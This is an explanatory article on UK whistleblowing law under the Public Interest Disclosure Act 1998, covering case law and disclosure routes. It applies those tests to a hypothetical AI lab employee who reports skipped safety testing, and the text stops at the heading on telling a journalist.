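# The UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 and protection for AI lab whistleblowers

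## What is the Public Interest Disclosure Act, and whom does it protect?

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is Great Britain's whistleblowing law. It lets people at work bring a legal claim against an employer who punishes them for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Parliament inserted most of its rules into the Employment Rights Act 1996 (the 1996 Act), so lawyers cite them by their section numbers there, such as section 43B or section 47B.

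### Origins

A run of disasters and financial scandals in the 1980s and 1990s led to the Act. *The Whistleblowing Framework* (2013), a call for evidence from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, cites examples including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the collapse of Barings Bank and Robert Maxwell's fraud. Investigators found that staff had known about the risks. Some had been too frightened to raise them, some had raised them without result, and some had raised them in the wrong way. Campaigners reached the same conclusion about the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987, the Clapham Junction rail crash of 1988 and the fraud at BCCI, a bank that regulators closed in 1991.

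Before the Act, the law gave whistleblowers little protection. If an employer sued for breach of confidence, the whistleblower could argue that the disclosure was in the public interest. That defence did not help whistleblowers who were dismissed, disciplined or denied promotion.

MPs first tried to fill the gap with private member's bills, which come from backbenchers rather than the government and usually fail. Tony Wright's 1995 bill and Don Touhig's 1996 bill both failed. Richard Shepherd, a Conservative, introduced another in 1997, which Public Concern at Work, a whistleblowing charity now called Protect, helped to draft. The government supported this bill on condition that it amend the 1996 Act rather than create a new area of law. It also had the unusual joint backing of employers' groups (the Institute of Directors and the Confederation of British Industry) and the Trades Union Congress.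 The bill received Royal Assent on 2 July 1998, and its main provisions came into force on 2 July 1999.

Because of the government's condition, whistleblowing became an employment right, alongside unfair dismissal and redundancy pay. Workers have to enforce it themselves, and people tied to an organisation by something other than a work contract are not covered by default. Protect has since complained that Parliament rushed the bill through with little debate about who should be protected, and much of the later litigation has been about that question.

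### A claim after retaliation

The Act created no regulator and put no general duty on employers to investigate disclosures. In a parliamentary debate on 2 July 2025, the minister acknowledged that employers have no such duty and that some ignore disclosures as a result (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Employers also do not need to have a whistleblowing policy, according to the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, quoted by Protect, described the result as "only an after-the-event remedy for whistleblowers".

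The Act's protection depends on a "protected disclosure", which is roughly a report of one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and must make it to a permitted recipient. Section 47B gives a worker who has made a protected disclosure the right not to suffer a detriment for it. A detriment is bad treatment short of dismissal, such as demotion, reduced hours or harassment. Section 103A makes an employee's dismissal automatically unfair if the disclosure was the only or main reason for it, so the employer cannot defend the dismissal as reasonable. Workers who are not employees cannot use section 103A. If they lose their contracts for whistleblowing, they claim for detriment instead.

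Neither claim has a qualifying period, so protection starts on the first day of work. It continues after the person has left, and compensation has no upper limit. For most of the Act's history these were large advantages over an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, which required a period of service and had capped compensation. The Employment Rights Act 2025 narrows the difference. It provides for uncapped protection against ordinary unfair dismissal after six months in the job, as the law firm Littler notes in *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed*. The whistleblowing provisions will still matter for people in their first six months, for workers who are not employees, and for anyone whose employer mistreats them without dismissing them.

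### How a claim runs

The time limit for most tribunal claims is six months for events on or after 1 October 2026 and three months for earlier events, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A worker demoted on 30 September 2026 therefore had until late December to file, while one demoted a day later has until the end of March 2027. If the retaliation is a series of linked acts, the time limit runs from the last of them. A tribunal can admit a late whistleblowing claim only if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it in time.

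A dismissed employee who wants interim relief must apply within seven days of the dismissal, much sooner than for the main claim. Interim relief is an early order that keeps the employee's pay or job going until the full hearing, and a tribunal grants it only if it thinks the claim is likely to succeed. The longer limit for the main claim did not change the seven-day deadline, although the government is now consulting on extending it to 14 days. An employee who misses the deadline can still bring the main claim, but loses the chance of a salary in the meantime.

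The full hearing takes place before an employment tribunal, a court-like body for workplace disputes. The tribunal decides whether the disclosure met the statutory tests and whether it caused the employer's actions. A worker who wins a detriment claim can be compensated for injury to feelings and health as well as for financial loss. If an employee was unfairly dismissed, the tribunal can also order the employer to take them back.

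A tribunal rules on how the employer treated the worker. It does not order the employer to fix the danger the worker reported, so a worker can win a large award while the danger remains. In 2013 the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills described a system in which the tribunal could pass a claim's details to the relevant regulator, but only if the claimant gave permission and it was clear which regulator was the right one.

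### Who counts as a worker

The basic definition of a "worker" is in section 230(3) of the 1996 Act, which Lady Hale set out in the UK Supreme Court's *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019). Limb (a) covers anyone with a contract of employment. Limb (b) covers anyone with a contract to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of the individual's own profession or business. A consultant who runs a business and invoices several clients is therefore usually not covered, but a nominally self-employed person who works personally as part of one firm's operation may well be.

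Section 43K, *Extension of meaning of "worker" etc. for Part IVA* (2014), widens the definition of "worker" for whistleblowing purposes. An agency worker counts if the agency, the end user (the firm where they work), or both largely set the terms of the engagement in practice. It was unclear which of the two the worker could sue. In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust* (published by Employment Cases Update), an employment judge struck out an agency employee's claims against the hospital trust where she worked. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal, Mrs Justice Simler read the section more broadly, so that the end user is an employer for this purpose if it and the agency both substantially determined the terms.

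Section 43K also covers some contractors who work for a business at a place the business does not control. The government's guidance gives the example of a plumber whose company sends them to repair hotels. The plumber has protection in relation to the company, because the company is not the plumber's customer. The provisions also cover trainees, student nurses and midwives, police constables, and self-employed NHS practitioners such as GPs and dentists.

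According to the same guidance, other self-employed people, volunteers, non-executive directors, members of the armed forces, and Crown employees who work for the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are unlikely to be protected. Each case depends on its facts, and a job title settles very little. For the outside contractors and evaluators who test AI systems, protection depends largely on how their contracts work in practice. The rules on who is protected may also change, because the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade opened a separate consultation on employment status in *Make Work Pay* (2026).

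The Act's coverage of charity trustees is unsettled. Kate Dearden, the minister responsible, said in a May 2026 written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Charities* (2026), that the protections do not currently apply to them. But Protect points to the case of Nigel MacLennan, who lost his role as a trustee after raising governance concerns. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found a strong argument that being a trustee is akin to an occupational status, which could allow a claim.

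### How the courts have drawn the boundary

MacLennan was one of several people who found out whether the law covered them only by going to court. Bates van Winkelhof, a law firm partner who had raised concerns about money laundering and bribery, had to go to the Supreme Court to establish that partners can be workers. Chris Day, a junior doctor who had warned about understaffing, had to go to the Court of Appeal because his working relationship was split between a hospital trust and the body that coordinated doctors' training.

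*Gilham* extended the Act's protection furthest. Claire Gilham, a district judge in the north-west of England, complained of a lack of secure courtrooms, a severe increase in workload and administrative failures after cost cuts and a local court closure. She claimed that fellow judges and court staff then bullied, ignored and undermined her, and that someone told her the problem was her "personal working style choice". Her whistleblowing claim failed at three levels because judges hold an office and don't work under a contract.

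The Supreme Court agreed that Gilham did not work under a contract. Statute fixes the main terms of a judge's service, and Gilham had trouble identifying her employer because the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice share responsibility for judges. The separation of powers was also evidence against any intention to make a contract. She was therefore not a worker on the ordinary reading of the 1996 Act.

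Gilham won on human rights grounds. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds that include a person's "status". Lady Hale held that the law treated Gilham less favourably than other people at work because of her occupational status. The government could have justified the difference by showing a legitimate aim, but it put none forward, and there was no evidence that ministers or Parliament had ever considered judges when deciding whom to protect. The court therefore used its power under the Human Rights Act 1998 to interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights "so far as it is possible", and read limb (b) as including holders of judicial office. Lady Hale saw no threat to judicial independence, since a judge with a safe way to complain internally has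 less reason to go public.

Six years later, the same argument failed for job applicants in the Court of Appeal's *Phyllis Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). Sullivan had applied unsuccessfully for posts with the council. She complained to the council, and in a letter to her MP, about what had happened at her interviews. According to Employment Cases Update's summary, the council found the complaint unsubstantiated and did not give her the further review that its policy provided for. She claimed that this refusal was a detriment for whistleblowing.

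Sullivan could point to a similar group that already had protection, applicants for certain NHS jobs. Local Government Lawyer reports that Lord Justice Underhill concluded she was not in a "materially analogous position" either to workers or to those applicants. *Whistleblowing*, a note on the case by the law firm Hill Dickinson, adds that any difference in treatment was justified in any case. The court also rejected her argument on the alternative ground that she had suffered the alleged detriment as a member of the public making a complaint, not as an applicant.

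The two cases differ mostly in what Parliament had done beforehand. Nobody had considered whether to protect judges. Parliament had considered job applicants in 2015 and chosen to protect only those applying to the NHS, after a review by Sir Robert Francis of how the health service treated staff who spoke up. The Court of Appeal declined to disturb that choice. A group that Parliament has overlooked therefore has a better chance of gaining protection in court than one it has considered and excluded.

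Protect, which intervened in the appeal, thinks it makes little sense to protect NHS job applicants but not others. The NHS rule covers applicants for finance and premises jobs who may never meet a patient, while an applicant anywhere else has no remedy if an employer rejects them for whistleblowing in their last job. Sullivan's own case was quite different from this kind of blacklisting, but the ruling still prevents blacklisted applicants outside the NHS from bringing a claim.

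### What Parliament has changed

The largest set of amendments came in 2013. In *Parkins v Sodexho*, reported in 2002, a tribunal had ruled that a breach of a worker's own employment contract counted as a breach of a legal obligation, so workers could "blow the whistle" on a private grievance. Ministers believed that claimants were doing this to seek uncapped compensation and that employers were settling to avoid the risk, though *The Whistleblowing Framework* concedes that the evidence was anecdotal. Parliament responded by requiring workers to have a reasonable belief that their disclosure is in the public interest.

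The 2013 reforms also relaxed the older requirement of good faith, so that workers would not have to meet both that and the new public interest test. Before then, a claim failed if the disclosure was made in bad faith. Now the claim can still succeed, but the tribunal may cut the compensation by up to 25%. The reforms also made co-workers personally liable for retaliation, and the employer is liable too unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the retaliation. This change followed the inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, where fear of bullying by colleagues had kept staff quiet.

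In 2015 Parliament introduced annual reporting by prescribed persons, the regulators and other bodies that the government names to receive disclosures. Whistleblowers had often heard nothing back from these bodies and assumed that nothing had happened. In its consultation page *Whistleblowing*, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills attributed part of this problem to a lack of information, since prescribed persons owe duties of confidentiality. Regulations made in 2017 now require most prescribed persons to publish a report on the disclosures they receive.

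The most recent change, which took effect on 6 April 2026, added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing in section 43B. Workers could already report it, but only under another heading such as danger to health and safety, as the government explains in its factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*.

These rules apply in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has parallel whistleblowing rules, which a 1998 order added to the Employment Rights (Northern Ireland) Order 1996. In *Gilham*, the Supreme Court treated the two sets of rules as equivalent and extended both to judges. But employment law is devolved in Northern Ireland, so amendments to the Employment Rights Act 1996 do not automatically apply there.

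## What must a worker prove to be protected?

A whistleblowing claim must pass several tests, and failing any one ends it. Most of the tests, in sections 43A to 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, concern what the worker said, what they believed and whom they told. The last, from sections 47B and 103A, concerns the employer's reason for acting.

### Information

Section 43B requires a "disclosure of information", and for some years tribunals took this to rule out allegations. They relied on *Cavendish Munro v Geduld*, in which an insurance broker's fellow directors had removed him from the board. His solicitors sent them a letter that described his complaints only in general terms, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the letter gave no information. The tribunal gave the example of a hospital, where someone who reports that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that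 sharps were lying around yesterday conveys information, but someone who tells the hospital "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" makes an allegation.

In *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018), Lord Justice Sales held in the Court of Appeal that a statement can be both information and an allegation. Karen Kilraine, who ran projects to raise school standards for a London council, had complained repeatedly about colleagues. The council suspended her while it investigated whether she had made unfounded allegations, and later made her redundant. An employment tribunal struck out three of the four disclosures she relied on. It had assumed that an allegation could not also be information, which Lord Justice Sales said was wrong in law. A disclosure must have "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the listed failures, but it may also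 accuse someone.

Kilraine still lost. Her letter of December 2009 complained of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining", which was too vague to show anything on the Act's list. Her email of June 2010 recounted what her line manager had said when she raised a safeguarding concern about a school. That was specific enough to count as information, but her evidence did not identify any legal obligation that she believed the council was breaching when she sent the email. On appeal, her representatives pointed to the council's statutory duties to have arrangements for protecting children. The Court of Appeal said that one unsupportive response from one manager did not tend to show that the council lacked such arrangements.

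The setting can supply detail that the words leave out. Lord Justice Sales gave the example of a hospital worker who takes a manager to the ward, points at the sharps and makes the same bare accusation about health and safety. That accusation would qualify, but the worker would have to explain the setting in the claim form and in evidence so that the employer could dispute it. A worker who writes down the facts at the time avoids this problem.

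### Reasonable belief in a relevant failure

The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show at least one relevant failure. Section 43B now lists seven kinds:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to any individual's health or safety
- sexual harassment
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of information about any of these

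Each category of wrongdoing covers wrongdoing that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. Brabners' *Whistleblowing and sexual harassment* reports that this is also true of the newest category, sexual harassment. The list is closed, so reckless or unethical conduct counts only if it also fits one of the categories.

The worker does not have to be right about the law, as the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Students told Mr Babula, an American who worked at the college, that their previous lecturer had spent business lessons teaching religion and had told Muslim students he wished for a September 11 incident in London. Babula contacted the CIA and the FBI and then, on their advice, the Metropolitan Police. He believed the lecturer had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal chairman decided that the lecturer could at most have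 incited religious hatred, which was not an offence at the time.

That finding defeated the claim because the Employment Appeal Tribunal had held in *Kraus v Penna* that a worker could not rely on a legal obligation that did not exist, however reasonably they believed in it. The Court of Appeal overturned this part of *Kraus*. Mondaq's *Protection when whistle blows but no foul* quotes Lord Justice Wall's holding that "a belief may be reasonably held and yet be wrong". The worker must actually hold the belief, and a tribunal then judges objectively whether it was reasonable. Babula's case went back for a rehearing. Guy Dehn, the director of Public Concern at Work, told the Law Gazette that the old rule had in effect required employees to take legal advice before speaking up.

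Whether a disclosure was true is still evidence of whether the worker reasonably believed it. The Court of Appeal judgment in *Babula* sets out guidance from an earlier case, *Darnton v University of Surrey*, on how a tribunal should treat a disclosure that turns out to be false. Workers who pass on something they heard may reasonably be mistaken. A worker who claims to have seen it personally will find that harder to argue, and one who knew it was untrue can hardly have held a reasonable belief. Workers need not work out every defence the employer might have. In *Bolton School v Evans*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that requiring them to do so would undermine the protection.

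In *Kraus*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal also interpreted the word "likely", in a way that is less helpful to anyone who warns about something that has not happened yet. Mr Kraus had told a company called Syltone that it might breach employment law, depending on what it did next. The tribunal read "likely" as "more probable than not", so believing that a breach was possible, or that there was a risk of one, was not enough.

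It is less clear how far that reading still stands. *Babula* overruled *Kraus* on whether the worker has to be right about the law, but that is separate from how probable the failure must be. An employer can therefore still rely on the stricter meaning of "likely", though the Court of Appeal would be free to reject it. The wording of the list softens the effect of that meaning. The health and safety heading covers a likelihood that someone will be "endangered", so a worker who reports a machine with no guard would only have to think that people are in danger or probably will be, not that an accident is more probable than not.

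### Reasonable belief in the public interest

The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure "is made in the public interest". Parliament added these words in 2013 without defining them. In the leading case, *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal applied them to borderline facts.

Faegre Drinker's *Whistleblower Protection* (2017) describes the case of Mr Nurmohamed, a senior manager at a firm of estate agents, who told his superiors that someone was manipulating the internal accounts to understate profits. This reduced the commission due to him and more than 100 other senior managers. The firm dismissed him. He had money at stake, as did everyone else he said the manipulation had harmed. According to Devereux Chambers' *Long awaited Court of Appeal decision considers public interest test*, the tribunal nevertheless found that he believed he was acting in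 the interest of the 100 managers, and that they were a large enough section of the public.

The Court of Appeal also found for Nurmohamed, but it did not set a minimum number of people. The character of the interest matters more than how many share it, as the Whistleblowing International Network's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* explains. The court gave tribunals four factors to consider:

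- how many people's interests the wrongdoing affects
- what kind of interests they are, and how badly it affects them
- the nature of the wrongdoing, including whether it was deliberate
- who the alleged wrongdoer is

A large number of affected colleagues helps to show a public interest, but is not enough on its own. Doyle Clayton's *When is a Whistleblowing Disclosure in the Public Interest?* notes that the court told tribunals to be cautious about private workplace disputes, even those involving several workers. The court also accepted that when a worker complains about a breach of their own contract, other features of the case can make it reasonable to see a public interest. The test is therefore flexible, and its outcome is hard to predict for complaints about pay or conditions. It should be much easier to meet for a worker who reports that people outside the firm are in danger.

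### Crimes, legal advice and failures abroad

A disclosure that meets all of these tests still does not qualify if the worker "commits an offence by making it" (section 43B(3)). The most important such offence is under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime for Crown servants and government contractors, among others, to disclose certain information about intelligence, defence or international relations without lawful authority. A contractor who commits this offence by giving a document to a newspaper has no whistleblowing claim, however serious the wrongdoing the document reveals. Disclosing the same information through an authorised channel may still qualify, because the offence requires a lack of lawful authority.

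Lawyers face a narrower restriction. They cannot claim protection for passing on legally privileged information that they received from a client seeking advice.

The location of the wrongdoing is much less of an obstacle. Section 43B(2) makes it "immaterial" whether the failure happens in the UK or elsewhere, and whether British or foreign law applies to it. An employee in London can therefore make a qualifying disclosure about a dangerous practice at a plant overseas. The section does not determine whether someone who works abroad can bring a claim in a British tribunal.

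### The right recipient

A qualifying disclosure is protected only if the worker makes it by one of the routes in sections 43C to 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. The conditions get stricter as the recipient is further removed from the employer. The table lists the main routes.

| Section | Recipient | What the worker must show, besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 43C | The employer | Nothing more |
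| 43C | Another person responsible for the failure | A reasonable belief that the failure relates solely or mainly to that person's conduct, or to something for which that person has legal responsibility |
| 43D | A legal adviser | That they made the disclosure in the course of obtaining legal advice |
| 43F | A prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the failure falls within the matters assigned to that body, and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
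| 43G | Anyone else, including the press | A reasonable belief that the information and any allegation are substantially true; no purpose of personal gain; one of the three gateways described below; and that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances |
| 43H | Anyone else, including the press, where the failure is exceptionally serious | A reasonable belief that the information and any allegation are substantially true; no purpose of personal gain; that the failure is exceptionally serious; and that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances |

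Section 43E also lets workers go directly to a minister if their employer is someone appointed by a minister under statute, or a body with members appointed in that way. If an employer's own procedure sends reports to someone outside, such as an external hotline, a worker who follows it counts as having told the employer.

A worker who distrusts their managers can go straight to a prescribed person without first reporting to the employer, as long as they meet the "substantially true" condition. As *Darnton* shows, Parliament put that condition in sections 43F, 43G and 43H but left it out of section 43B, so a worker can report a worrying document to the employer without deciding whether its contents are true. To take the same document to a regulator, the worker must reasonably believe that its contents are substantially true.

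Going to the press under section 43G is much harder. The worker needs at least one of three gateways:

- They reasonably believe the employer will subject them to a detriment if they tell the employer or a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person exists for this kind of failure, and they reasonably believe that evidence is likely to be hidden or destroyed if they tell the employer.
- They have already disclosed substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

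A worker can rely on a fear that evidence will be concealed or destroyed only where there is no prescribed person, because a worker who can go to such a body is expected to do so. Without this ground, a worker with no prescribed person to turn to would have to alert the people who might destroy the evidence. A gap in the list of prescribed persons therefore removes one protected route and makes another slightly easier to use, though the worker must still satisfy the other conditions in section 43G.

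Whether the disclosure was reasonable is the hardest of these to predict. A tribunal must consider who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing or likely to happen in future, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence that the employer owed to someone else. If the worker had already reported the matter, it also considers what the employer or prescribed person did about it, or might reasonably have been expected to do. If that earlier report went to the employer, the tribunal considers whether the worker followed the authorised procedure.

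Protection depends heavily on whom the worker tells. In *Babula*, the chairman who rejected the claim said he would have accepted the reports to the CIA and FBI as protected if they had qualified. He thought it reasonable for an American with the September 11 attacks in mind to call them. He might have decided differently if the same report had gone to a tabloid.

Section 43H does not require a gateway, so a worker with evidence of a serious enough failure can go public without first telling the employer or a regulator. A reasonable belief is enough for most of the conditions, but section 43H requires that the failure "is of an exceptionally serious nature". On a literal reading, a worker who reasonably but wrongly believed the failure was that serious would not be protected by this route.

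### The reason for the employer's treatment

A worker who has made a protected disclosure still loses if the employer acted for some other reason. How large a part the disclosure must have played depends on what the employer did. For a detriment, section 47B requires that the employer acted "on the ground that" the worker made the disclosure. The courts ask whether the disclosure materially influenced the treatment, which means more than trivially. Section 103A sets a higher bar for dismissal, where the disclosure must be the only or main reason. A disclosure that accounts for a third of an employer's motives is enough to win a claim over a demotion, but probably not one over a dismissal.

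The employer holds most of the evidence of motive, and in an unfair dismissal case the employer must show the reason for the dismissal. This burden helps the worker less when the person who made the decision sincerely believed a false story. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019) describes such a case. Ms Jhuti made protected disclosures during her trial period at Royal Mail. Her line manager responded by bullying her and creating a false record of poor performance. Royal Mail then asked another employee to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was off work with stress, anxiety and depression and could not present her side. The decision-maker had no reason to doubt the record and dismissed her for poor performance.

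The employment tribunal rejected Jhuti's dismissal claim because the decision-maker had acted in good faith. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, but the Court of Appeal restored the tribunal's ruling. In the Supreme Court, Royal Mail argued that Jhuti did not need a dismissal claim because she could claim for the detriments her manager had inflicted. The court rejected this argument because Parliament had created a separate right for people dismissed for whistleblowing and had excluded dismissal from section 47B. It held unanimously that if someone above the employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed for one reason, but hides it behind an invented reason that the decision-maker adopts, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal. The court called the facts extreme and did not expect many similar cases. In most cases, a tribunal will still look only at the decision-maker's reasons.

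Cases are harder when the employer admits that the dismissal followed from the disclosure but objects to how the worker made it. The Court of Appeal considered such a case in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). Ling Kong, the bank's head of financial audit, had outstanding or better-than-expected appraisals every year. She warned that the bank was using a contract template designed for interbank lending in deals with non-bank companies, without enough safeguards. On 22 October 2018, she raised this with the head of legal, Jenny Harding, and questioned Harding's legal awareness of the issue. Harding walked out and slammed the door. Kong emailed her the next day, saying that she had no concern about Harding's integrity but again referring to "legal awareness". The tribunal found the email conciliatory. Harding said that she could no longer work with Kong, and the bank dismissed Kong on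 3 December.

The tribunal found that the disclosure had materially influenced Harding's treatment of Kong, but Kong had brought her claim about that treatment too late. The three senior people who dismissed her did so mainly because she had questioned a colleague's competence. Kong therefore won her ordinary unfair dismissal claim but lost the whistleblowing one.

Protect intervened in her appeal. It accepted that an employer can sometimes separate a disclosure from the behaviour around it, known as the "separability principle", but argued that tribunals were taking the idea too far. Disclosures nearly always upset someone, which is why the people who make them need protection. Lady Justice Simler, who gave the main judgment, said the principle was only a label for a step in finding the real reason, not a rule of law. A tribunal must ask whether the employer's reason is separate from the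 disclosure, or so closely connected "that a distinction cannot fairly and sensibly be drawn". She upheld the tribunal's decision.

In Littleton Chambers' *Kong in the Court of Appeal*, Nick Siddall and Grahame Anderson, the barristers who had acted for the bank, deny that the ruling was a setback for whistleblowers. They argue that a dismissal either was or was not for the disclosure, and that the court only restated what the statute requires. Their account of the legal test is fair, but it plays down how the test works in practice. Telling a head of legal that her department has missed a flaw in a contract already implies a criticism of her work. Kong lost because she made that criticism explicit, even though the tribunal found her wording careful. Workers who report a colleague's mistake would be wise to describe the mistake without mentioning the colleague, though many will find that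 impossible. In January 2023 the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal in *Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Ltd* (2023) because Kong's application raised no arguable point of law.

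## Would the Act protect an AI lab employee who warns about safety?

No UK tribunal appears to have ruled on a warning about the safety of an AI model, so the best guide is to apply the general tests to an invented but plausible case. Ruth is employed in the London office of an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. In its published safety policy, the lab promises that before releasing a new model, it will run ten tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. To meet a launch date, managers stop after four tests. In two of those, the model gave more useful help with growing a dangerous virus than any earlier model had. The lab releases it anyway. Ruth tells her manager, then the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), and then a journalist. The lab dismisses her.

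### Telling a manager

Ruth's report to her manager is likely to be protected. The Act sets no extra conditions for a disclosure to an employer, so she only has to show that hers qualifies under section 43B. People who work in AI have doubted that warnings like hers would qualify.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections are "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This objection is weaker in Britain than in the United States because section 43B also covers danger to the health or safety of any individual, whether or not anyone has broken the law, so an employee need not name a statute. The objection still holds for harms that are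 lawful and not physical. For example, an employee who thinks a model will concentrate political power in a few companies would struggle to fit that concern into any of the section's categories.

Ruth's information must also tend to show danger, and the lab could argue that an unfinished test shows only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The two worrying results make her case much stronger. If her email says only that managers "ignored the safety policy", it will be too vague, like the letter in *Kilraine*. She should write down which tests the lab stopped, what the finished tests found and who could be hurt.

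Probability is a harder problem. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people in Britain. If "likely" means more probable than not, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Kraus*, she can't claim that an attack is likely. But the health and safety heading in the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers danger rather than harm, including danger that already exists. Once the model is public, Ruth can argue that people are in danger now, without relying on the word "likely".

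The lab might argue that the risk is too small to count as a danger. Spread over about 70 million people, Ruth's estimate gives each person a risk of death of roughly one in seven million a year. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, treats one in a million a year as very low in its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). However, the same document has a separate guideline for disasters, which says that an accident killing 50 or more people is an intolerable risk if its chance is more than one in 5,000 a year. Ruth's estimate of one in 1,000 is well above that limit. HSE wrote these figures for industrial hazards and they do not bind a tribunal, but the disaster guideline would help her show that a reasonable person could see a danger here. She would also need some basis for her estimate, and estimates of this kind are very uncertain.

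No appeal ruling seems to settle whether a small chance of a very large harm "endangers" anyone. In *Fincham v HM Prison Service*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that an employee was describing a danger to her health when she said she was under pressure and stress. That suggests the test is fairly easy to meet, but her stress was already happening, while Ruth is warning about something that may never happen.

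Ruth could also argue that the lab breached a legal obligation, but this is harder because its safety policy is voluntary. Google faced a similar complaint in August 2025, when 60 UK MPs and peers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed in 2024, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and publishing safety information about the model only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Even if the signatories were right, breaking a voluntary pledge does not necessarily break the law. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that conduct can be immoral or contrary to guidance without breaching a legal obligation, and that a worker who relies on this heading needs more than a belief that something is wrong.

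Ruth may be able to find a law that the lab broke as well as its own policy. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their business without exposing the public to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. In a case about legionella bacteria at the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger is enough to breach this duty. No court seems to have applied the duty to an AI model, and the lab would argue that any danger comes from criminals who misuse its product.

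California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, fits Ruth's case more closely. It requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so if it covers her lab, breaking the policy may have been illegal. Section 43B(2) lets a worker rely on a breach of foreign law. Under *Babula*, she doesn't have to be right about either statute, as long as her belief is reasonable.

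### Telling the AI Security Institute

It is doubtful that the Act would protect Ruth's report to the Institute, because the Institute does not appear to be a prescribed person. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, as amended up to April 2026, does not list it. Ministers then signed another amending order, which was due to come into force on 2 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026). The Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, announced that day that it had become a prescribed person (SIA, 2026), but the Institute does not seem to have become one. Anyone about to make a report should check the latest list.

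Ruth can still use section 43G, and her earlier report to her manager meets one of its three alternative conditions. The main dispute would be about whether the disclosure was reasonable. A confidential report to the government's own specialists should be easier to justify than almost any other outside disclosure. But Ruth would have to take the risk of disclosing before a tribunal could decide whether it was reasonable.

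If she had gone to the Institute first, she would have needed one of the other gateways, which require a fear of retaliation or of evidence being destroyed. The lab could avoid this by naming the Institute in its whistleblowing procedure, because a report to the Institute would then count as a report to the lab.

Other bodies on the list could receive parts of Ruth's concern. The table gives the most relevant ones.

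| Body | What it can receive | Use to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Nothing as a prescribed person, on the list to April 2026 | Section 43G only |
| Health and Safety Executive | Risks to workers, and to the public from work activities, in the industries where it enforces the law | Possible, but it may be the wrong enforcer for an office |
| Local authorities that enforce health and safety law | Matters that may affect the public's health and safety and arise from people's work | A good fit on the wording |
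| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Regulation of services under the Online Safety Act 2023, among other matters | Useful only if the concern is about a regulated online service |
| Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection and freedom of information law | Little, since her concern is not about personal data |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Sales and services that harm consumers' interests, and competition | Possible if the lab misled customers about its testing |
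| Members of the House of Commons | Any matter that appears elsewhere on the list | Probably her best prescribed route |

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) confirms in *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* that workers can make protected disclosures to it. But HSE's *Local authority enforcement allocation* explains that local authorities are the main enforcers in offices. For a researcher worried about biological weapons, the prescribed person may therefore be the borough council. The law could protect her report, but the council is unlikely to know what to do with it. She would not necessarily lose protection by going to HSE instead, because section 43F requires only a reasonable belief that the matter falls within the body's remit.

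Ruth could avoid choosing between them by telling an MP. MPs can receive disclosures about any matter assigned to another body on the list, including risks to the public from people's work. That wording is broad enough to cover Ruth's concern, though a lab could argue that it was meant for more ordinary hazards, and no tribunal seems to have decided the point. MPs also have no power to inspect a model or stop its release. The lack of a prescribed person for AI is therefore partly a legal problem and partly a practical one. Ruth probably has someone she can safely tell, but the body best able to assess her evidence is not on the list.

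The overlap between these remits also makes it risky for Ruth to rely on a fear that the lab will destroy evidence. That ground applies only where there is no prescribed person, and the lab could argue that HSE, the council or her MP is one.

### Telling a journalist

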